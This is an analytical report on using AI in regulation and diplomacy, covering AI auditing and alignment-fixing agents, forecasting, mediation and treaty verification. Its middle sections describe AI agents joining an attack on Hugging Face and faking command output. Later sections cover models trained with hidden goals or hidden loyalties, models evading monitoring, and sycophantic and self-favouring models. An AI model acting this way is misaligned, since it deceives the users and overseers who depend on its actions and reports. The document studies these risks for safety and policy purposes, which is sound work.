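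- A *material-model-change trigger* would specify when an update changes a system so much that the agency has in effect amended its rule and must go through a new legal process.
- Under *deference to audit*, judges would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and check whether it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

For the American review of new models, the dossier would show which version of the software graded a developer's model. If an update doubled the number of models the software classified as covered, the trigger could require the government to justify the change before using it. Caputo thinks current AI is good enough for the basic arrangement, provided agencies test it in each field and add legal safeguards.

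His proposal largely answers the part of the argument about reasons, because a judge with such tools could question an agency's evidence more closely than most judges can today. It does less for a company that wants to challenge one decision. An audit might show that a system is right 98% of the time, but a developer whose model is in the other 2% needs someone to review its own case. Peterson's warning applies here too, since fixed audit standards would show a later government what it could get away with.

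The dossier also doesn't make anyone responsible for a decision. A legislature could require a named official to sign each one, but an official who signed 500 in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. The developer would know whom to sue, but the official might not be able to explain why she signed. Caputo's proposal therefore answers only part of the argument for human control over decisions that AI makes on its own.

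### Which uses of AI the arguments count against

The argument about suppliers applies even when a government uses AI only as a tool. Software that picks out suspicious steps in a log determines what staff look at, so it matters who made it. The problem is more serious when an AI adviser recommends rules for its own developer, and worse still when an AI has delegated authority. In each case, though, an agency could answer the objection by changing supplier or running its own tests on the system, without giving AI less to do.

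The possibility of unlawful orders matters most when governments delegate authority to AI, especially authority to use force or close a business. It matters much less when AI only advises, because people still have to carry out its recommendations and can refuse. Using AI as a tool can weaken this check if an agency replaces staff with it, since five people with good software may be able to do what once took 50. An agency that kept its staff and used the software to examine more cases would avoid this.

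Gradual disempowerment is a reason to be wary of delegating work to AI across the whole state, and of AI advice that politicians follow when they choose and write laws, but it is hardly a reason to reject a single tool. If the European Commission's 36 specialists used software to read developers' logs, the EU would need its citizens' work as much as before. A regulator that refused such software might find it harder to restrain the companies whose products were replacing workers.

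The duty to give reasons counts against delegated authority wherever someone has a right to contest the decision, unless an official examines contested cases afresh. It also counts against an adviser AI whose advice officials cannot explain in their own words. A tool raises little difficulty if staff can reproduce its findings. The NSA director could defend a designation by showing that testers had twice used the model to break into a practice network. His defence would be much weaker if he could cite only an adviser AI's estimate that the model was dangerous.

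## How well AI does the work of oversight and policy-making so far

AI has done well on tasks where someone could check the result, by repeating a test or waiting to see whether a forecast came true. There is much less evidence on how well it makes judgements, such as whether a developer has shown that its model is safe, or how well it forecasts events too rare for its accuracy to be measured.

### Finding and fixing faults in models

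A tester who audits a model by hand invents situations in which it might misbehave, plays them out and reads the transcripts. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates this. One model plays the user and steers the conversation towards an opportunity to misbehave, and another grades how the tested model behaved.

Researchers can test an AI auditor by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked an AI agent to discover it. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many separate agents raised the rate to 42%. The task was much easier when the auditor knew what to look for. An agent that started from a description of a fault and wrote its own tests could tell a faulty model from a normal one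 88% of the time.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can also fix faults after an audit and show that the fixes work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to train each of ten well-known faults out of a small open model. The faults included deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

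Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor that looked for cheating. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and separate software scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

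(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by training the model for only one test. They also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

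The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri's conversations the retrained models behaved better than the originals on almost every fault. But when the agents had only one test to work with, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A regulation that named a single benchmark could therefore reward developers for fixes that fail elsewhere.

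Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

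The comparison favored the agents. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and were judged on the best one. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would appear about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human idea reduced the fault while leaving the model's other abilities intact. A researcher who could see the results might have corrected this. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The Petri results are stronger evidence that the methods work, because the researchers did not use those results to pick the winners.

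The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher, so they can cheaply produce many candidate fixes for a fault that people have already defined and can measure. Human direction added little at that stage, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Petri supplied both the target and the final score, so some of the improvement may be specific to Petri. The authors also point out that agents like these have no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test.

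### Research without a score to improve

Much of a regulator's work has no such score. An official who reads a developer's case for releasing a model has to decide what evidence would settle it and whether the developer has supplied that evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested AI on research that calls for similar decisions. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

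The agents did all the engineering without human help, but Kirgis and colleagues rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken, then dismissed them after trying them on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the failures recurred.

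The agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well for Chen and colleagues. In that earlier work, an agent learned after each half-hour of training whether it had made progress, whereas these agents had to judge for themselves whether an approach was failing and whether to start again. The same model could therefore be very useful to an agency for improving an existing test, but unreliable at deciding which test the agency needs.

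The AI reviewers' performance was more encouraging for oversight. The agents had to send them drafts, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. AI was better at finding weaknesses in the work than at repairing them, and finding weaknesses is the larger part of a regulator's job. However, a reviewer that rejected everything would look just as good on two bad papers, so the result does not show that AI can recognise sound work.

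The study covered only two papers, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, so its result is an early indication. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. A fairer test would give other human researchers the same six days and have the graders judge both sets of papers without knowing who wrote them. It should also include some good papers, to see whether AI reviewers accept them.

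### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents produced far more text during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than any group of people could read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three people, one of them from Redwood Research, investigated the attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

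The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do nearly all the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work. The three people read many of the messages and some parts of the transcripts, usually parts the agents had picked out.

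The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or tampering with records. For each search, an agent listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote reports. The investigators concluded from this work that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a command's output.

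The investigators could verify some of this well. To check whether their record was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With a sample of that size, this result supports METR's conclusion that the transcripts covered the agents behind at least 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators used software to estimate them. They tested the estimates against about 139,000 known times hidden from the software. Half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although estimates were less reliable where known times were scarce.

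The investigators had less success with the agents' interpretations. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the faked commands, which the investigators found only in follow-up analysis. They then added a search specifically for tampering. In one transcript, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, but the agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, and the investigators admit that they often had to defer to it. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI.

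The inquiry is good evidence that AI can turn a record too long for people to read into a timeline and a set of leads. It provides no overall error rate, because nobody knows what a complete human reading would have found. Investigators could estimate one by having people read 20 randomly chosen transcripts in full and comparing their notes with the agents'. At two million tokens per transcript, the reading would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. Investigators could also plant invented episodes in a large record and count how many the agents found. Either test would be better evidence of whether an agency can rely on AI investigators than another inquiry in which nobody knows the right answer. METR's team began work more than two weeks after the attack had died down, so it would also be useful to run the agents during an incident.

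### Forecasting events and policies

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The gap had not been closing steadily. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, AI systems trailed the professionals by 11, 9, 18 and then 20 points in four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

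AI then improved quickly. ForecastBench tests AI systems and people on a changing set of forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems were probably level with *superforecasters*, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. On 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

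Several people dispute how much these results prove. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that humans made in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to account for two years of different questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published by Telling the Future, comes from a writer with the opposite interest, because he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. He too regards tournament results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests, although he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

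A more technical objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for questions it takes from prediction markets, where people bet on events. That price is already a good forecast, so a program that merely copied it would do well. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received. About one in 20 could appear to beat the price by luck, and after he allowed for the number of comparisons, none did reliably better. The human superforecasters did not reliably beat the price either. An agency therefore gains little accuracy from an AI forecaster where a busy market already exists, and would want one mainly for questions on which nobody is betting.

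Most policy questions are of that kind. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. An official can learn from a good answer whether a restriction is likely, but not whether it would do any good. For that, the official needs a *conditional* forecast, which estimates what will happen with and without the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year ago the institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff think AI still trails the best humans, and they expect gradual improvement.

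Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official about a policy's effect. Suppose that a law would halve the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year. Legislators are more likely to pass it when they see signs of danger:

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an attack with the law | Chance of an attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 20% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
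| Calm | 80% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Because the law passes mostly when there are signs of danger, the correct conditional forecast is a 12% chance of an attack if it passes and about 8% if it does not. An official who compared only those two numbers would conclude that the law makes attacks more likely. To estimate the law's effect, the forecaster has to compare situations that are alike except for the law.

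AI could make many such comparisons with little effort, and at least one company tries to. The answers are hard to check because a country cannot both pass a law and not pass it. To get around this, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, which gives them a true answer to compare with the AI's forecast. The results should show whether AI can separate cause from coincidence in a simple world, though a real legislature is much harder to predict.

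AI policy poses an extra problem because good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten cites a forecast from earlier in the summer of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026. Human and AI forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when progress is unusually fast. Some experts think the underestimates are a run of related errors that may not continue. Until it is clear which view is right, a testing agency should be careful with AI forecasts of what the next model will be able to do.

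Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. If an AI adviser gives each of a group of events a 1% chance and the true chance is 3%, it takes about 290 separate events to detect the error reliably. An agency that received ten such forecasts a year would need about 29 years to collect enough of them.

More relevant evidence on politics may come soon. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts on the same questions by political experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems from three companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. Readers will be able to compare the three groups' accuracy as the events are decided.

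AI forecasters' research could also be useful to an agency. Telling the Future describes Preseen's agent reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents, and its writer thinks AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. A small regulator could use such research to follow AI rules in dozens of countries, even if it made the final forecasts itself.

### Briefs, laws and public consultations

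Officials often work from a *policy brief*, a short account of what a piece of research found and what a government might do about it. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models could write them. The researchers collected 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, and used those human briefs as a standard. Across 18 tasks, the models completed passages, summarised findings, wrote all or part of a brief, and checked claims against the papers.

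Wu and colleagues found that the models' briefs repeatedly left out essential findings, invented numbers or causes, used language too technical for the reader, and made vague recommendations with little support. Some of this is easy to improve. After training on 639 further examples, a fairly small model scored higher across the tasks than GPT-4o, a much larger one. But another AI model graded the writing, and the tested models are now well out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how often the best current models make these mistakes. The task was also narrower than the real job, because each brief covered one paper, whereas an official writing AI rules usually has several studies that disagree.

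The first step in legal work is finding the right text. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches 3,653 documents on AI governance, including bills, city policies and national strategies, and answers questions with citations. On 360 test questions, its *recall* (the share of relevant passages it found) was 83.0%, compared with 80.5% for the best existing method they tried. Its recall was 99.1% on an older legal test that supplied the right documents in advance.

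The difference between 83% and 99% matters for legal review, because most of the difficulty is in finding the right bill, the right version, and the definitions and exceptions that a clause depends on. If a duty depends on three passages and a system has an independent 83% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 57% of the time, and a company that relied on its answer could miss an exemption or a deadline. Recall fell to 73.7% when the researchers switched off repeated searching.

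Gaikwad and colleagues also watched 24 people use the system to study two AI bills that were new to them. The participants took citations as a sign that an answer was reliable but rarely opened them. Professional lawyers might be more careful, but agencies would have to test whether their own staff check the citations.

The British government has evaluated AI on a more routine task, sorting the public's answers to consultations. In May 2025 it published results for a tool called Consult, which the Scottish government had used on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the tool then assigned each response to one or more themes. Officials also read every response. The government reported that the tool's results usually matched the officials' and that the differences hardly changed the ranking of themes.

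This is a strong test of sorting because people did the whole job again, though the government was judging its own product. The ranking of common themes is also a lenient measure. In a consultation on AI rules, one engineer might point out that a definition accidentally exempts the most dangerous models, while 500 people send the same campaign letter. Software could correctly file the engineer's answer under "concerns about definitions", and officials might still miss the most useful response. A better evaluation would ask experts to mark the responses that ought to change the policy, then count how many the tool brought to officials' attention.

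None of these tests shows whether an adviser AI would help officials make better decisions when the evidence conflicts. Researchers could test this by giving officials files on older models whose behaviour after release is now known, including cases in which two evaluators had disagreed. The officials would decide whether each model needed further safeguards, with an adviser AI's help on a randomly chosen half of the files. To detect a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 70%, the trial would need about 90 decisions with AI and 90 without, which 45 officials could provide by judging four files each. If researchers had the adviser give wrong advice on a few extra files, they could also measure how often officials noticed.

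### Mediation

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in the journal *Science* in October 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, most of them in small groups that discussed divisive political questions. Each person wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several statements that the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the most predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

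Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants, not professionals. The result shows that AI can write a fair summary of what a group thinks, for far more groups than human mediators could serve.

The participants had no reason to hide their views, had nothing to lose by agreeing, and did not have to carry out what they agreed. Governments negotiating over AI would need something different, since the mediator AI that Brundage proposes would receive secrets from parties that want different things.

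Each party would have a reason to mislead an AI mediator. Suppose a government wants a developer to delay a release by a month and would pay for the delay, which is worth $6 million to the government and would cost the developer $4 million. A mediator that split the difference would suggest a payment of $5 million, and each side would gain $1 million. If the developer claimed that the delay would cost it $5.5 million, the suggested payment would rise to $5.75 million. But if the government also claimed that the delay was worth only $4.5 million to it, the mediator would find no possible deal, and each side would miss out on the $1 million it could have gained.

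Better reasoning alone cannot remove this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a deal is worth, and it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. The theorem assumes that the mediator cannot check what the parties tell it. An AI mediator could do better if it could inspect the developer's accounts or test results and confirm the true cost. In such a dispute, it might therefore help more by verifying claims than by finding compromises.

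An experiment could test this with real money. Researchers would privately tell each negotiator in a pair what various deals were worth to them, so only the researchers would know the best available deal. Some pairs would negotiate alone, some with a professional mediator and some with an AI mediator. In half of the AI cases, the mediator could inspect documents that proved each side's costs. The researchers would measure how much of the possible gain each pair achieved and whether people who lied to the mediator earned more. The negotiators should include experienced diplomats and company lawyers, since they are the most likely to look for ways to exploit the AI mediator.

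## Whether officials and rival states can trust the tools

In Shulman's example, ChatGPT recommends light rules that suit OpenAI. An official cannot tell from the answer alone whether anything has gone wrong, because light rules may be the best policy. If something has, the model may have made a mistake, such as misreading a law, or it may have an unintended bias towards its maker or towards whatever the official seems to want. Or somebody may have given it a *hidden loyalty*, a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its stated user.

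Honest errors, biases and hidden loyalties call for different checks. People can find honest errors by comparing answers with the facts. A bias may not be visible in any single answer but still show up across a few hundred. A model with a hidden loyalty might answer thousands of questions well and fail its user only on the one that matters to the person it secretly serves.

### Honest error

The usual safeguard against a tool's mistakes is a person who reviews its advice, but the advice influences the reviewer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying breast scans and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures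 were 82% and 45.5%. If officials behaved the same way and an adviser AI was wrong about 100 files, novices would correct about 20 of them and veterans about 45.

An experiment with actual officials looks more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other evidence pointed against a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. However, officials may defer too much to both. The civil servants also took part soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, which may have made them unusually wary.

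A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none when officials decide how far to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course for regulators could therefore make over-reliance worse. An agency could check for this by having staff record their own verdicts on a random sample of files before seeing the tool's, though this would use up some of the time the tool saves.

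### Bias towards the user or the maker

AI models tend to flatter the people who use them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Officials' satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore poor evidence that its advice is good. The same adviser could also make two ministers who disagree about a rule more certain of their opposing views.

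Many people also see a political slant in AI models' answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), about 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Perceived slant does not prove that a model is wrong, because an accurate answer can displease one party more than the other. But it gives a Republican official a reason to discount the model's advice on AI rules.

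There is less direct evidence of bias towards a model's maker. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models grading summaries tended to score their own above others that people considered equally good. If an agency used a developer's old model to grade the developer's new one, the marks might be lenient even if nobody at the company intended it. The models in these studies are now old, so an agency would need to repeat the tests on the version it planned to use.

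Bias is harder to catch when every statement is true. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that journalists can mislead readers through their choice of facts. An adviser AI could likewise describe every occasion when a rule delayed a useful product and leave out the accidents that rules prevented. Shulman would test such a text by checking whether it gives readers false beliefs on questions with known answers. A briefing that made officials overestimate the harm done by past regulations would fail this test even if every sentence in it were true.

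### Hidden loyalties

Shulman compares searching for hidden loyalties in AI models to searching for secret weaknesses in Windows. If Russian or Chinese security agencies found one that the CIA had put there, they could stop using the software. But they cannot find every flaw in such a large program, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that Windows is safe. He thinks the same may be true of AI models, and that the stakes are higher because an army that relied on AI throughout its operations could find that the AI was working for its supplier.

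*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test of inspection in which four teams investigated a model without being told what objective it concealed. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. A government that can only send questions to a supplier's model is in much the same position as the fourth team. Anthropic's AI auditors did worse in the later test described in the previous section, missing the planted goal more than half the time even when they pooled their findings.

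These exercises probably overstate how well inspection would work in a real case. The investigators knew they were in an exercise, and a real saboteur could prepare for the auditors' methods. Auditing a single compromised model also does not show how often auditors would flag a sound model as compromised. Developers report that some models can evade monitoring, so good behaviour under observation is only partial evidence that a model is sound.

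### What each remedy can show

A tool's track record on checkable questions is the best evidence of how prone it is to honest mistakes. Forethought suggests that trusted forecasting systems with strong records could also bring rival parties' expectations closer together. A track record is much weaker evidence that a tool is loyal to its user. If a model would betray its user in one situation out of 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests would have only about a 10% chance of including such a situation.

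Most officials and voters cannot examine a model themselves, so they have to rely on people who can. Shulman wants each political faction to have people it trusts involved in building or auditing the models, much as both parties help supervise American elections. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Republicans may find more credible because of Musk's standing with them.

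The source of advice matters most when the advice is unwelcome. A conservative legislator might think there is a 50% chance that a proposed AI rule is needed. If she expects a model built by her opponents to recommend the rule 90% of the time when it is needed and 80% of the time when it is not, its recommendation raises her estimate only to 53%. If she expects a model built by her allies to recommend the rule 80% of the time when it is needed and 10% of the time when it is not, its recommendation raises her estimate to 89%. However, her allies may still be poor auditors, even if she trusts their motives.

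Comparing several independently built models helps to expose a fault that only one of them has. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that two or more have one is about 3%, and those models would also have to favour the same side to outvote the third. Comparison works less well against the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found in models from different companies, or against a preference for light regulation that all the suppliers have.

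Inspecting a model's internals could reveal a disposition that doesn't show in its answers. But a clean result shows only that the available methods found nothing, so Shulman would also try to make hidden dispositions harmless, for example by requiring a majority vote among several systems. Wiblin suggested that both parties could inspect all the training data and retrain the model to see whether they got the same result. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have slipped vulnerabilities into software whose code anyone could read. Fuller records would still help, because a saboteur would have more chances to make a revealing mistake.

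### A mediator AI, step by step

Rival states have all these problems and also expect each other to cheat. If two governments want to agree on when each must warn the other about an AI accident, the mediator AI that Brundage proposes could help them in four steps.

1. *Confidential inputs.* Each government privately estimates how much it would gain from each possible rule. A low threshold brings it more warnings but also makes it reveal more of its own failures. It does not hand these estimates over yet.
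2. *Agreed criteria.* The governments decide together what would make one compromise better than another.
3. *Joint inspection.* Both sides examine the mediator and use their own AI systems to look for bias, leaks and ways to manipulate it. They confirm that the version they inspected is the one that will run, and only then enter their estimates.
4. *Proposal.* The mediator recommends a rule and deletes the estimates. Either government can refuse.

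The choice of criteria can decide the result. Suppose that the governments enter these estimates, in points:

| Each side reports accidents that cost more than | Gain to state A | Gain to state B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 9 |
| $10 million | 4 | 5 |
| $100 million | 6 | 2 |

The mediator will propose $1 million if the governments want the highest total gain, or $10 million if they want the worse-off side to do as well as possible. The two governments have to choose between these goals themselves before the mediator can help.

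Even a mediator that leaked nothing would reveal something through its proposal. Under the second criterion, state A could work out that B gains no more than 4 points from the $100 million rule, because otherwise the mediator would have proposed that rule. A government that could run the mediator repeatedly with different estimates would learn more each time, so the parties would need to limit the number of runs.

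Brundage's proposal also requires proof that the inputs will stay secret. One way to provide it is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that shields data from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this technology is better suited to limited tasks on a single AI chip than to work spread across a large cluster. The most capable mediators would probably need many chips. The parties could instead use a smaller model, or jointly guard the building that houses the chips and rely less on the chips' own protections. Neither choice would stop the parties from lying to the mediator, and experiments on AI mediation have not yet tested that problem.

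### AI inspectors under a treaty

Once states have an agreement, they need to know whether the other side is keeping it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. One is to have AI review the code at organisations capable of breaking the ban. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

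Under such a system, each state would first declare those organisations and their data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a treaty based on computing power also has to set a threshold above which a violation becomes possible and specify which chips to track. Inspectors then need a reliable record of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to interpret this record.

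An AI inspector would read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what is relevant to the treaty. For example, it might report that a program contains a banned training method without revealing the rest of the program. Human inspectors would investigate the finding, and the host state could contest it.

The host's main fear is that the AI inspector will leak secrets. The host could insist on a single yes-or-no verdict each day. A year of verdicts could carry at most 365 bits, about as much as 45 characters of ordinary text, whereas a long written report could hide much more. But a bare "no" would give human inspectors little to investigate, so the states would need a procedure for releasing more detail after a suspected violation.

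The other state's main fear is that the host will deceive the inspector. Scher notes that outsiders would have to verify that the right review happened every time it was needed. The AI inspector would also have to be competent, resist manipulation and not try to sabotage the inspection. Each state might bring its own AI inspector to read the same records in a sealed facility, and the two states could send disagreements to human experts. They would no longer need to trust a single model, but the host would have to guard against leaks through two inspectors.

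No AI inspector can review code in a laboratory that a state has kept secret. Scher cites research that found that about half of the innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced AI chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. For secret projects, though, he gives priority to whistleblowers and intelligence work. He also suggests short-notice inspections like those that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, although no state has ever requested one.

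### When one state is behind

Shulman regards the period before every state can build good AI and consult its own as the hard case. One state has a large lead, and a weaker state is considering a deal that would set safety standards and share the benefits of AI. The weaker state cannot build a comparable model to assess the deal. The leader's model could assess it, but the weaker state cannot rule out a hidden loyalty without examining the model closely. The leader will not hand over a copy, because its bargaining strength comes from its lead in AI.

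The weaker state could still use a model it does not trust. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the weaker state's own models could cross-examine the leading state's model, applying his idea that a weaker model can question a stronger one. The leading state's model would have to answer consistently, and if it relied on an experiment, the leading state might have to announce the method in advance and film the work.

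Cross-examination works best on claims that the weaker state can break into checkable parts. Suppose the leader's model calculates that a deal would give the weaker state 30% of the income from a shared AI project. The weaker state's models could check the contract and the arithmetic. They would have much more trouble checking a forecast that the project will earn $1 trillion, because an honest forecast and a slanted one might both rest on plausible assumptions. Shulman expects cross-examination to close only part of the gap.

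The two states could instead use an older model that both can copy and inspect. The leading state would give nothing away, and the weaker state could test the model for as long as it liked. But the leading state could use its stronger private models to find inputs that steer the shared model in its favour. The weaker state would therefore want strict limits on what each side could submit, and enough time to study the other side's submissions.

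### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have only begun to talk about arrangements like these. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They later scheduled the next round for 27 November.

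The incident channel still needs much of what the mediator example assumed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

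Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned other safeguards but did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance. This would be difficult because a log can show that an officer pressed a button but not that the officer considered the decision. Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

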